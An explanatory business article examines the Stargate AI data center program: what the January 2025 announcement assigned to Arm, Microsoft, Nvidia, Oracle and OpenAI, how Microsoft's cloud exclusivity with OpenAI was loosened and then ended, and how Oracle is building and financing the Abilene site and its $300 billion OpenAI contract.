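# Stargate's initial technology partners: Arm, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI

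## What did the January 2025 announcement say each partner would do?

Stargate is a program to build data centers in the United States for OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, announced it on 21 January 2025, with a planned investment of $500 billion over four years. They named five "key initial technology partners": Arm, a British designer of processors; Microsoft, which runs the Azure cloud service and was already OpenAI's largest investor; Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips; Oracle, a software company that also rents out computing through its cloud service, OCI; and OpenAI itself. In the announcement, "Stargate" means a new company that would invest the money, but OpenAI later also used the name for building projects outside that company.

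### Why the plan needs so much power

Developers train a large language model by repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well. This takes so much arithmetic that they split the work across many thousands of specialized chips, which usually sit close together because they constantly exchange results. Running the finished model also takes chips, every time a user sends a question. The industry calls the chips, the servers and the data centers that house them "compute".

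Builders describe these sites by electric power, since power is often harder to get than land. A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough for about 700,000 households according to SiliconANGLE's *New details emerge about Project Stargate as Meta discloses $60B+ AI investment* (2025). A single rack (a cabinet of servers) of the Nvidia type planned for Stargate draws 120 kilowatts, according to Flaherty's *ARM boost in $100bn Stargate data centre project*, published that week. That is about as much electricity as 84 homes use, and a gigawatt would power some 8,300 racks if none went to cooling. Because cooling also takes power, some companies count in IT-gigawatts, which include only the power that reaches the computers.

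The January announcement contains no gigawatt figure. By September 2025, SoftBank was calling the pledge a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment", or $50 billion per gigawatt.

### The event at the White House

Donald Trump presented the plan in the Roosevelt Room on his first full day back in office, alongside OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, SoftBank chief executive Masayoshi Son and Oracle chairman Larry Ellison. Nobody from Arm, Microsoft or Nvidia spoke. In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) described Stargate as a new American company that would invest at least $500 billion and create over 100,000 jobs "almost immediately". He offered emergency declarations to speed up power plant construction, but no public money.

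Son said he had promised Trump $100 billion of investment a month earlier, Trump had asked for $200 billion, and he was now back with $500 billion. But he said SoftBank and its partners would start deploying $100 billion immediately, "with a goal of" $500 billion within four years. The written announcement likewise says the company "intends to invest" $500 billion, and uses "will" only for the $100 billion.

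Ellison gave the most concrete account that day, saying that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were under construction in Abilene, Texas, and that the site would grow to 20. He spent the rest of his time on health records and cancer vaccines, and did not say how much Oracle itself would invest.

The Abilene project predated the announcement. The research firm SemiAnalysis had publicly described the site four months earlier. The first $100 billion reportedly included projects already under way, including Abilene (S&P Global, *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure*, 2025), so it is hard to tell how much of it was new spending.

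### Who was on which list

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), which SoftBank co-signed, is just over 300 words long. It sorts seven companies into three overlapping groups: equity funders, which invest in Stargate in return for ownership; technology partners, which supply or operate the computing system but do not necessarily invest; and two lead partners, which run the venture.

| Company | Technology partner | Equity funder | Lead partner | Task in the announcement |
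|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Operational responsibility; build and operate the system |
| Oracle | Yes | Yes | No | Build and operate the system |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | No | Build and operate the system |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | No new task; OpenAI keeps buying more Azure |
| Arm | Yes | No | No | None |
| SoftBank | No | Yes | Yes | Financial responsibility; Son as chairman |
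| MGX (an Abu Dhabi investment firm) | No | Yes | No | None beyond funding |

The announcement named Oracle and OpenAI as both funders and technology partners. It named Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia only as technology partners, so it did not say that any of those three would pay for a data center.

### What each technology partner was to do

OpenAI and SoftBank gave a substantive task only to Oracle, Nvidia and OpenAI, writing that the three "will closely collaborate to build and operate this computing system". The announcement did not specify how they would divide the work, who would own the servers or who would pay Nvidia for the chips.

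In the same weeks, Flaherty listed Nvidia as the chip supplier, and S&P Global expected Oracle to operate the Abilene data center. Nvidia had worked with OpenAI since 2016, and Oracle had agreed in June 2024 to supply it with cloud capacity on OCI. For both companies, Stargate looked like a much bigger order for what they already sold to OpenAI.

Microsoft's only stated role in the announcement was as a supplier to OpenAI, which "will continue to increase its consumption of Azure", Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft had nothing to build or run at any Stargate site under the announcement. S&P Global observed that the partners were not presenting Microsoft as a "frontline participant" and counted its ambiguous position among the venture's weaknesses.

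In March 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion data center project that would include a supercomputer, also named Stargate, due in 2028. On the day of the January 2025 announcement, RTÉ noted that it was unclear whether the new venture was an update of that plan. The new venture listed Microsoft only as a technology partner. Microsoft also disclosed that day that it had exchanged its exclusive hold on OpenAI's cloud business for a right of first refusal, meaning the first chance at new work (Nolan, 2025, *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?*).

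The announcement lists Arm as a partner but gives it no task. At the White House, Son thanked Nvidia and Microsoft by name but did not mention Arm, although SoftBank owned about 90 percent of it, according to Quartz. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, explained the company's involvement to the trade press that week. The data centers would use Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, which pairs a general-purpose processor, or CPU (Grace), with the graphics chips that do most of the AI arithmetic (Blackwell). "With Grace Blackwell the CPU is ARM," Haas said.

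Haas was right about the chip, but Arm licenses designs that other companies turn into products, and the design inside Grace dated from 2021. Nvidia would have used it with or without Stargate. *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified* (Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues, 2025), published two days after the announcement, includes the words "Arm Is Fake News" in its subtitle. The phrase is rude, but it is close to accurate about the role the announcement gave Arm.

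OpenAI was a technology partner, an owner and the operator of Stargate, and the infrastructure was "for OpenAI". People close to the project told the Financial Times that OpenAI would be the only customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI emerges as sole customer for proposed Stargate AI infrastructure project*. heise online's *Stargate project should only benefit OpenAI* cites one of them as saying that the aim was to provide data centers for OpenAI and not for the world. Altman reportedly told colleagues that OpenAI would hold 40 percent of Stargate and that the venture would act as an extension of OpenAI, according to New Straits Times' *OpenAI, SoftBank commit US$19bil to Stargate AI data centre* (2025).

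If OpenAI is the only customer, Stargate's income has to come from OpenAI, so anyone who lends to Stargate is relying on OpenAI to pay its bills.

### What the companies had agreed

As far as the announcement shows, very little of this was binding. OpenAI and SoftBank wrote that they were looking at more sites "as we finalize definitive agreements". A definitive agreement is the final contract, which fixes prices, quantities and penalties. Being a technology partner on 21 January thus meant only that the lead partners had named the company as one. It did not oblige Nvidia to deliver a chip or Oracle to open a building, although either might have had separate contracts that did.

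Son told Trump the day before that "we signed to make this happen", but he did not specify what they had signed. It was presumably a preliminary agreement among the funders, which would fit with final contracts still being on the way. On SoftBank's website, *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) carries a standard notice that actual results may differ from its forward-looking statements.

At the end of January 2025, the new company was still looking for a chief executive and a board, S&P Global reported. In June, Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, said that Stargate had not formed yet, according to Stocktwits. In February 2026, The Decoder relayed a report that the joint venture had hired no staff.

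### Whether the money existed

Elon Musk attacked the plan within hours. "They don't actually have the money," he wrote on X, adding that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured" and that he had this on good authority. Musk had reasons to want the project to look weak, because he ran a competing AI company, xAI, and was suing OpenAI. He was also a close ally of the president who had just announced it.

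Altman replied "wrong, as you surely know" on the same platform and invited Musk to visit the first site. He added that what is good for the country is not always best for Musk's companies. He did not give a figure for SoftBank's money.

An unnamed person familiar with Stargate gave figures for the companies' finances in CTV News' *Elon Musk bashes the US$500 billion AI project Trump announced*: SoftBank had $24.3 billion in cash, Oracle had $11 billion, OpenAI had recently raised more than $10 billion, and MGX had $100 billion in capital commitments. Fortune (2025) put SoftBank's cash at about $30 billion. These figures do not fully answer Musk's claim, which was about money secured, because cash in a company's accounts is not cash pledged to one project. But the partners did not need all $500 billion at the start of a four-year building program, and they could borrow or find more investors.

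Within days of the announcement, reports gave different figures for the partners' pledges. The Financial Times reported, according to SiliconANGLE, that OpenAI and SoftBank would each put in about $15 billion at first. Mascarenhas and Efrati reported $19 billion each in *OpenAI, SoftBank Each Commit $19 Billion to Stargate Data Center Venture*, based on what Altman had told colleagues. Oracle and MGX would add a combined $7 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics. With the $19 billion figure, the pledges total $45 billion. The partners still had to find the other $55 billion of the $100 billion they had promised to start deploying "immediately", much of it as debt, and another $400 billion after that.

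OpenAI's own share of the funding looks the least secure. It pledged $19 billion, but Data Center Dynamics pointed out that the company had raised around $20 billion in its entire history, some of it in cloud credits instead of cash, and was probably running at a loss. OpenAI would therefore have to sell more shares or borrow to fund the venture that was supposed to build its data centers.

Patel and colleagues concluded that Musk and Altman were both partly right. SoftBank had nowhere near enough money for the whole plan, but construction in Texas was real. They thought only the first phase was certain, and it made up only part of the $100 billion. That seems the fairest reading of that week's evidence, though Musk never substantiated his figure of under $10 billion.

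At the World Economic Forum in Davos, a CNBC interviewer asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, whether Microsoft would invest directly in Stargate. Nadella replied that Microsoft was investing $80 billion that year and that he was "not particularly in the details of what they're investing" (Pringle, 2025, *Satya Nadella says he’s ’good for $80 billion’*). Pressed on Musk's claim, he did not take a side and said, "all I know is I'm good for my $80 billion."

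The $80 billion Nadella mentioned was Microsoft's budget for its own data centers, which the company had announced weeks earlier. GeekWire confirmed this with a person who had direct knowledge, after the line spread quickly and some people took it to mean that Microsoft was putting the money into Stargate. Nadella had said in the interview that the money was for building out Azure, which would serve OpenAI's models and other companies' models.

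## How did Microsoft's exclusivity become a right of first refusal, and what happened to that right?

Microsoft's cloud, on which Nadella was spending $80 billion, had been OpenAI's exclusive provider since 2019. That exclusivity ended the day Stargate was announced, and Microsoft gave up most of what remained of the arrangement over the next 15 months.

### How OpenAI came to depend on Azure

OpenAI started out running its research on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a competitor to Microsoft's cloud. Its 2016 deal with AWS provided $50 million of computing for $10 million in committed funds, according to an internal Microsoft slide deck that GeekWire found in court filings. The contract was up for renewal that September. Nadella contacted Altman, who soon emailed Musk, then a fellow leader of OpenAI, that he had negotiated "a $50 million compute donation" from Microsoft over three years. Nadella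 later testified that Microsoft gave OpenAI reduced prices early on and expected some promotional benefit in return, Quartz reported.

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would "become our exclusive cloud provider". The companies jointly announced that OpenAI would move its services to Azure and that the two would build supercomputers there (Microsoft, 2019). Microsoft invested again in 2021 and in January 2023, when it specified that Azure would "power all OpenAI workloads across research, products and API services" (Microsoft, 2023). An API, or application programming interface, lets other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's models.

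This wording required OpenAI to get its own compute from Azure and to use Azure to run the models it sold to other businesses. Microsoft later loosened these two restrictions at different times.

By mid-2024 OpenAI wanted more capacity than Azure was giving it. That June, Oracle (2024) announced that OpenAI would use its cloud, under the headline "OpenAI Selects Oracle Cloud Infrastructure to Extend Microsoft Azure AI Platform". The three companies presented Oracle's machines as an extension of Azure, so OpenAI was formally still using Microsoft's platform. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then clarified that it would use the Oracle capacity for inference (running finished models) and "other needs". All pre-training (the first and heaviest stage of training) of its most advanced models would stay on supercomputers built with Microsoft.

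Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Changes to OpenAI's Azure Exclusivity on New Cloud Capacity* cites an October 2024 New York Times report that OpenAI had been looking for other cloud suppliers and lower costs. According to the report, Microsoft cut its prices and allowed OpenAI to sign a roughly $10 billion deal with Oracle. In practice, OpenAI could already use other suppliers under the exclusivity arrangement if Microsoft agreed.

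### What Microsoft changed in January 2025

Microsoft published the new terms on 21 January. The main change replaced its exclusivity "on new capacity" with a right of first refusal (ROFR). This applied only to new capacity, so OpenAI still had to buy everything it had already agreed to buy.

Microsoft also wrote that it had approved OpenAI's ability to build additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". This separate permission suggests that OpenAI had needed Microsoft's consent even to build for itself. It seems to fit Stargate better than the ROFR does, since the new company was supposed to build data centers for OpenAI. But "primarily" is vague, and Microsoft did not explain whether the approval covered a Stargate site that also served ChatGPT's users.

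At the same time, and possibly in return, OpenAI made what Microsoft called a "new, large Azure commitment" to support all its products as well as training. Microsoft did not disclose the amount.

Everything else was to stay in place through 2030. Microsoft kept its rights to use OpenAI's intellectual property, including its models, in products such as Copilot. The two companies kept sharing certain revenues with each other. The OpenAI API also stayed exclusive to Azure, so although OpenAI could now look for compute elsewhere, it could not move its API business to a competing cloud.

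### How a right of first refusal works

Suppose that OpenAI wants 1 gigawatt of new capacity, and a rival cloud company offers to provide it for $12 billion a year over five years. Under a typical right of first refusal, the deal would go like this:

1. OpenAI takes the rival's offer to Microsoft before signing it.
2. Microsoft has a fixed period to decide whether it will supply the gigawatt on the same terms.
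3. If Microsoft says yes, it gets the business and the rival gets nothing.
4. If Microsoft passes, or lets the period run out, OpenAI may sign with the rival. If the two then change the terms in the rival's favor, OpenAI usually has to go back to Microsoft.

Under exclusivity, OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's consent to accept the rival's offer, even if Microsoft could not supply the gigawatt itself. If Microsoft had no right at all, OpenAI could sign with the rival immediately, without notifying Microsoft.

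A right of first refusal lets Microsoft see deals as they come up, take the ones it likes and decline the others without paying anything. For OpenAI, it means delays and perhaps worse offers, since a rival has less reason to spend months planning a site that Microsoft can claim at the end.

How much the right of first refusal burdened OpenAI depends on terms the companies never published, including how long Microsoft had to answer, whether it had to match a rival's price, and whether it could take only part of a contract. A week's wait would hardly have mattered, but a three-month wait could have lost OpenAI a site, because builders were competing for the same power supplies.

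OpenAI signed large contracts with other providers while the right was in force. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion in March 2025, and Oracle signed a far larger one that summer. Microsoft must have either passed on these deals or covered them in advance with its approval for research and training. It did not use the right to keep OpenAI on Azure, and if OpenAI needed Microsoft's answers, they came quickly enough for very large deals to close within months.

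The contracts do not settle the question of price matching. They also do not show how often Microsoft exercised its right, because a contract it took from a rival would have looked to outsiders like any other Azure order.

### What OpenAI paid to end it

The right lasted nine months. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft, under which OpenAI had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services and Microsoft would no longer have a right of first refusal to be its compute provider. GeekWire called the loss of this right "a significant concession in return for that certainty", which seems right. Microsoft wanted the very large Azure order, and in return it gave up a claim on contracts it might not have wanted.

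The companies signed this agreement as part of OpenAI's restructuring into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. After the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for OpenAI. Without the dilution from OpenAI's recent funding rounds, Microsoft's share would have been 32.5 percent.

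Unlike most of the January announcement, the $250 billion was a signed commitment, but it was for future purchases, and the companies published no schedule for them. On an earnings call the next day, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the commitment was not yet in the company's $392 billion backlog of contracted sales (Microsoft, 2025). By the end of the next quarter, the backlog had reached $625 billion, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*. OpenAI's new order equaled 40 percent of that.

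### What OpenAI did with its freedom

Six days after the right ended, OpenAI and Amazon announced a $38 billion contract for computing on AWS, Microsoft's biggest cloud competitor. Deals of that size usually take longer than six days to negotiate, so the talks probably began while Microsoft still had the right of first refusal.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Amazon extended their contract by another $100 billion over eight years as part of a funding round (The Decoder, *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly*, 2026). Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, but committed only $15 billion at first. The rest reportedly depended on OpenAI either going public or achieving artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work. OpenAI had now promised Amazon $138 billion in all, more than half of what it had promised Microsoft the previous October.

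OpenAI could rent as many chips from Amazon as it wanted, but it still faced limits on where it could sell its models, and Microsoft hosted much of what it sold. In a joint statement issued with the Amazon news, OpenAI and Microsoft said that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for "stateless" API calls, in which the model keeps no memory of earlier requests, including calls that came about through OpenAI's work with Amazon. Amazon became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for large businesses, but Frontier would keep running on Azure.

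Microsoft gave up that restriction two months later. CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, an article on Microsoft's annual report, dates the change to April 2026. The amended agreement that Microsoft announced allows OpenAI to offer all its products on any cloud. The three agreements compare as follows.

| Term | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
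| New compute for OpenAI | Microsoft has first refusal | OpenAI chooses | OpenAI chooses; Microsoft remains "primary cloud partner" |
| Where OpenAI sells | API on Azure only | API on Azure only until AGI; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, but first on Azure |
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models | Through 2030 | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
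| Revenue share | Both ways, through 2030 | Until an expert panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap |

OpenAI's products must launch "First on Azure" unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Both conditions have to hold, so Microsoft can apparently keep the first launch by choosing to add the missing capability, though the public summary gives no deadline for adding it.

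The revenue share changed in both companies' favor. OpenAI got a cap on its total payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft got payments that no longer depend on whether anyone declares AGI. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of Microsoft's revenue. The companies' announcement did not disclose the cap or the percentage. On its 29 April earnings call, Microsoft (2026) presented the result as a gain. Hood called the predictability of the payments "a real positive", and Nadella stressed that Microsoft would have OpenAI's models royalty-free until 2032.

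### Did Microsoft lose control or let go?

On paper, Microsoft lost a great deal. In 2023 it had the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, but by the spring of 2026 Microsoft's biggest competitor was supplying some of it and could also sell OpenAI's products.

Nadella had worried about something like this in April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest $10 billion more in OpenAI. He wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. (IBM chose Microsoft's software for its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft became the more powerful company.) GeekWire reported that Musk's lawyer presented the email in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft. On the stand, Nadella described the decision to invest as a "one-way door".

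Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI* quotes another of his letters, in which he wrote, "Right now we are a very thin layer on top of Nvidia", and said that OpenAI held all the intellectual property. He wrote that spending that kind of money "without controlling our own destiny" made no sense.

These documents are good evidence of what Nadella feared, but in the second one he complains about who held the technology, not who rented servers to OpenAI. Judged by that fear, Microsoft did fairly well. It made concessions on compute in every renegotiation, but it extended its access to OpenAI's models from 2030 to 2032 and kept that date when the license stopped being exclusive. Neither document shows how Microsoft decided what to do with its right of first refusal in 2025.

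Nadella gave his own account of that on the October 2025 earnings call, the day after the right ended. Kash Rangan, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, said there was talk that another large cloud company had taken business that was "rightfully Microsoft's". He did not name the company, but Oracle fits the description. Nadella answered that Microsoft turns down some demand it could serve, because the demand is too concentrated in one customer, one location or one type of equipment.

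Nadella's reasoning was about margins and reuse. An ordinary cloud customer pays for storage, general processing and databases as well as AI chips, and Microsoft earns money on all of them. A customer that wants only AI chips pays for just one of these, and Nadella said "that's really not a long-term business we want to be in". He said that each time Microsoft turns down such a deal, "the day after, I feel better". Microsoft also wants data centers that it can switch between its own products, its research and many outside customers. Hood said elsewhere on the call that such sites last 15 to 20 years. A giant campus built for one customer is harder to fill if that customer leaves.

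Nadella had good reason to say this, since a chief executive asked by an analyst about lost business will prefer to say he did not want it. Microsoft had also just accepted $250 billion of concentrated demand from OpenAI, so it can hardly have been avoiding OpenAI altogether. It may have been avoiding particular projects, such as very large single-purpose sites, but Nadella did not say which ones it had refused.

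Microsoft was also short of capacity. "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not," Hood told analysts on the same call. She said the shortage mainly affected Azure's customers, because Microsoft served its own products first. In April 2026 she expected it to last at least through the end of the year. *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity* (Hale, 2026) reports that by June Microsoft was turning to Amazon for extra capacity to run GitHub, its service for programmers. Microsoft therefore could not have supplied everything OpenAI wanted, whatever its contract allowed.

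It is more accurate to say that Microsoft chose not to take the contracts that went to others than that it lost control, but this slightly overstates how much choice it had. Microsoft could probably have taken some of those contracts at the expense of its other customers and its own products, but not all of them. Enforcing exclusivity would have held back OpenAI, in which Microsoft owned more than a quarter, and the right of first refusal was worth less to Microsoft when it had no spare capacity to sell. Microsoft seems to have done well to get $250 billion of orders as part of the deal that ended that right.

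Microsoft's investment in OpenAI has paid off, at least on paper. In planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft targeted a $92 billion return, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). By mid-2026, it had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had committed, CentrumXP reported. Oninvest cites a Financial Times estimate that the stake was worth just over $200 billion in May 2026.

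Microsoft did not get rid of the risk. Its filings suggest that around 70 percent of its AI revenue comes from OpenAI (Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). Citing the company's quarterly filing, dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and $10 billion in the next three months, about 11 percent of its revenue for that quarter. Those figures include OpenAI's revenue-share payments as well as its Azure bills. Over the same three months, the amount OpenAI owed Microsoft rose from $6 billion to $7.2 billion.

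## What have Oracle, Arm and OpenAI itself done since?

Oracle took on much of the OpenAI business that went to companies other than Microsoft, starting with Abilene, the first Stargate site to open. OpenAI uses the site, but other companies own the buildings and chips.

### Who does what at Abilene

The work at Abilene runs through a chain of companies:

1. Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency miner, developed the eight buildings on a campus belonging to the energy company Lancium, and it operates them.
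2. Oracle rents the buildings and fills them with Nvidia chips, which it buys and owns.
3. Oracle runs the chips as part of its cloud, OCI.
4. OpenAI uses the computing and pays Oracle for it.

Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* lists OpenAI as the end customer "via Oracle", and the research group Epoch AI says Oracle owns the chips. The new company announced in January is not part of this arrangement. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent and still have the chips.

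Oracle began delivering Nvidia racks in June 2025, and in September Crusoe announced that the first phase of the Abilene site was live. That phase has two buildings, according to RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which draws on satellite images, filings and company statements, reports that only one building was fully running by then.

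| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Crusoe's announcement, satellite images |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | State building filing, satellite images |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | Epoch AI's estimate |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | Oracle's earnings call |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | Epoch AI's estimate |

The September 2026 figure is the most reliable, because Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, gave it to analysts. Epoch AI got the November figure by assuming that the last buildings would take as long as the earlier ones. On 20 November Oracle still called the campus "nearly complete", so some of that capacity may not have been running yet. The full campus would draw about 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling and other overhead.

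That is smaller and later than the companies first suggested. Ellison had spoken at the White House of ten buildings growing to 20, and in March 2026 the technology site Tom's Hardware still gave mid-2026 as the completion date for all eight. But Abilene is a very large working data center. According to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese report on the September call, Magouyrk said OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra there.

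### The $300 billion contract

In July 2025, while Microsoft still had its right of first refusal, OpenAI and Oracle announced an agreement to develop another 4.5 gigawatts in the United States. On 30 June, Oracle had told investors that a contract with an unnamed customer would bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028, which begins in June 2027. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years, starting in 2027. CreditSights' credit note *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting* also describes a five-year, $300 billion contract.

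capefearadvisors, in *Oracle, Adding It Up*, a newsletter that went through Oracle's annual report, reported finding the $300 billion figure in neither company's own statements. But OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank did publish it, in their joint announcement of five new sites on 23 September 2025, which put the partnership at over $300 billion "over the next five years".

The years are less certain than the total. Five years from that announcement would end in 2030, while a five-year contract starting in 2027 would run until about 2032. The yearly amounts don't match neatly either, since $300 billion over five years averages $60 billion a year, twice the minimum that Oracle gave in June. Perhaps the payments rise steeply, or the companies enlarged the deal over the summer.

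On 9 March 2026, Oracle announced that it had completed the leases for all 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists four sites besides Abilene where Oracle is to own the hardware: Shackelford County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Port Washington in Wisconsin and Saline Township in Michigan. None of the four was running in April 2026.

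Shackelford, which the developer Vantage is building about 20 kilometers from Abilene, still had no computing online in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. Oracle said in its November statement that it expected to deliver the first racks of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, "in the coming weeks". Oracle had signed and leased the 4.5 gigawatts, but almost a year and a half after the agreement it had not announced that any of that capacity was running.

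Analysts asked in September about possible delays in New Mexico and Wisconsin. Magouyrk answered that construction was going well and that neither site affected Oracle's forecasts for fiscal 2027, 龙 reported. That is not very reassuring, because Oracle expected the large contract to start paying in fiscal 2028, so even a long delay might not show up in the 2027 numbers. Oracle was still working through the air permit application in New Mexico.

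### The expansion that went to Microsoft

In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped OpenAI's plan to enlarge the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts. Oracle called coverage of the site "false and incorrect". It said that two buildings were operational, the rest were on schedule and it had leased the 4.5 gigawatts.

Oracle's reply and the report are compatible. The companies had never finalized the lease for the expansion, as Tom's Hardware explained, and abandoning it did not affect the eight existing buildings. Epoch AI likewise concluded in April that OpenAI had "reversed course" and decided to put the capacity elsewhere. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), a Russian summary of a Datacenter Knowledge article, gives a less flattering explanation, that the companies had trouble with financing and revised their demand forecasts. Both explanations could be true, since a company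 that needs less capacity, or cannot finance all of it, has to choose among sites.

Microsoft took the adjacent land, which OpenAI no longer wanted, within six months of giving up its first claim on OpenAI's new computing. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects 672 megawatts of IT power there by the end of 2027, with Microsoft owning the chips and probably using them itself.

### How Oracle pays for it

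Oracle's backlog of contracted sales reached $455 billion in September 2025, according to its quarterly results, more than four times the level a year earlier. A year later it was $664 billion (Oracle, 2026). If the OpenAI contract is worth $300 billion and Oracle has delivered little of it, OpenAI accounts for roughly 45 percent of that total.

That can only be an estimate, because Oracle does not break down its backlog by customer. It does disclose any customer that accounts for 10 percent or more of its revenue, and it had none in fiscal 2026, which ended in May 2026. As capefearadvisors pointed out, that test covers only past sales. Oracle depends on OpenAI mostly for future sales.

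Oracle has to spend first to make them. Its capital spending rose from $21.2 billion in fiscal 2025 to $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026, and its borrowings rose from $92.6 billion to $129.5 billion. Oracle (2026) reported in June that its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, was minus $23.7 billion for the year. In the next quarter, Oracle spent $28.45 billion on capital projects, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*.

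Borrowing has also become more expensive for Oracle. It paid 6.10 percent on 40-year bonds in September 2025 and 6.85 percent on bonds of the same length five months later. A general rise in interest rates may explain part of the increase.

The most serious criticism is that Oracle's leases could outlast its contracts with customers. Fortune (2026) put Oracle's long-term leasing commitments at nearly $250 billion. These were tied to data centers with lives of 15 to 20 years, many of which Oracle expected to sublease for shorter periods. A five-year contract with OpenAI, for example, would leave Oracle with ten or more years of rent to cover.

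Oracle (2026) warns in the risk section of its annual report that its leases "typically do not align with the duration and pricing of customer contracts". It adds that if a key customer could not pay, Oracle might be left with years of commitments for space it did not need.

Investors have reacted badly several times. In December 2025 Oracle raised its planned capital spending for the fiscal year by $15 billion, to $50 billion, and its shares fell 10 percent in early trading, The Stack reported. In February 2026 the shares rose on a plan to raise up to $50 billion, then closed lower after Oracle said it was "highly confident" that OpenAI could meet its commitments (Roytburg, 2026, *Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds*). The Next Web reported that Oracle also cut up to 30,000 jobs, which the investment bank TD Cowen estimated would free $8 billion to $10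 billion a year.

Oracle has given several answers to its critics:

- Magouyrk told analysts in December 2025 that Oracle has no expenses for these large data centers until they operate. This helps with timing, but not if OpenAI runs short of money after a site opens.
- In June 2026 Oracle put the hardware that customers had prepaid or supplied themselves at $75 billion, which reduces what it has to borrow. Much of this came with contracts from the first half of 2026, so it may do little for the OpenAI contract of 2025.
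- Magouyrk said in September that every chip contract up for renewal that quarter had been renewed or resold at a 20 percent premium, mostly for chips at least four years old. This is Oracle's best evidence against the fear of worthless old hardware. But computing was scarce at the time, and the contracts were presumably much smaller than OpenAI's.

On 20 November 2026, Oracle said it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". It forecast positive free cash flow in the second half of fiscal 2028 and more than $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Oracle had raised $20 billion earlier that month, about half in stock and half in debt, according to *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (Faisal, 2026).

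The raise and the $20 billion of stock that Oracle had sold over the summer brought the total to the $40 billion or so that Oracle had forecast for fiscal 2027. But in June Oracle had also said that it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026, and by November it had issued more. The funding also includes vendor financing, in which suppliers give Oracle credit or more time to pay. "Fully funded" therefore means that Oracle has lined up the money to build, but it still needs OpenAI to pay it for years afterwards to repay that money.

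### Where Arm comes in

Arm designs processor architectures, which define the basic instructions a chip understands, and also sells ready-made designs for the cores that carry out those instructions. Companies that license either usually pay Arm a royalty on each chip they sell.

Arm's designs are in the machines at Abilene. Each full rack of Nvidia's GB200 system holds 72 Blackwell graphics chips and 36 Grace CPUs, and each Grace has 72 cores designed by Arm. The Grace chips run the operating system, prepare data and assign work to the Blackwells. The contribution Haas described is therefore real, but Arm makes it through Nvidia and doesn't need to deal with OpenAI or Oracle.

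Arm's role is smaller in the Vera Rubin racks that Oracle is preparing for Shackelford, because Nvidia designed the Vera CPU's cores itself. The cores use Arm's instruction set, so Nvidia still needs a license.

In October 2025 The Information reported that Arm was developing a CPU to accompany an AI chip that OpenAI was designing. In March 2026, 14 months after Stargate's initial partners were announced, Arm introduced the AGI CPU, its first data center processor to be sold as a finished chip. Meta was the lead customer, and Arm named OpenAI, which could buy the chip directly from Arm, among the other companies planning to use it.

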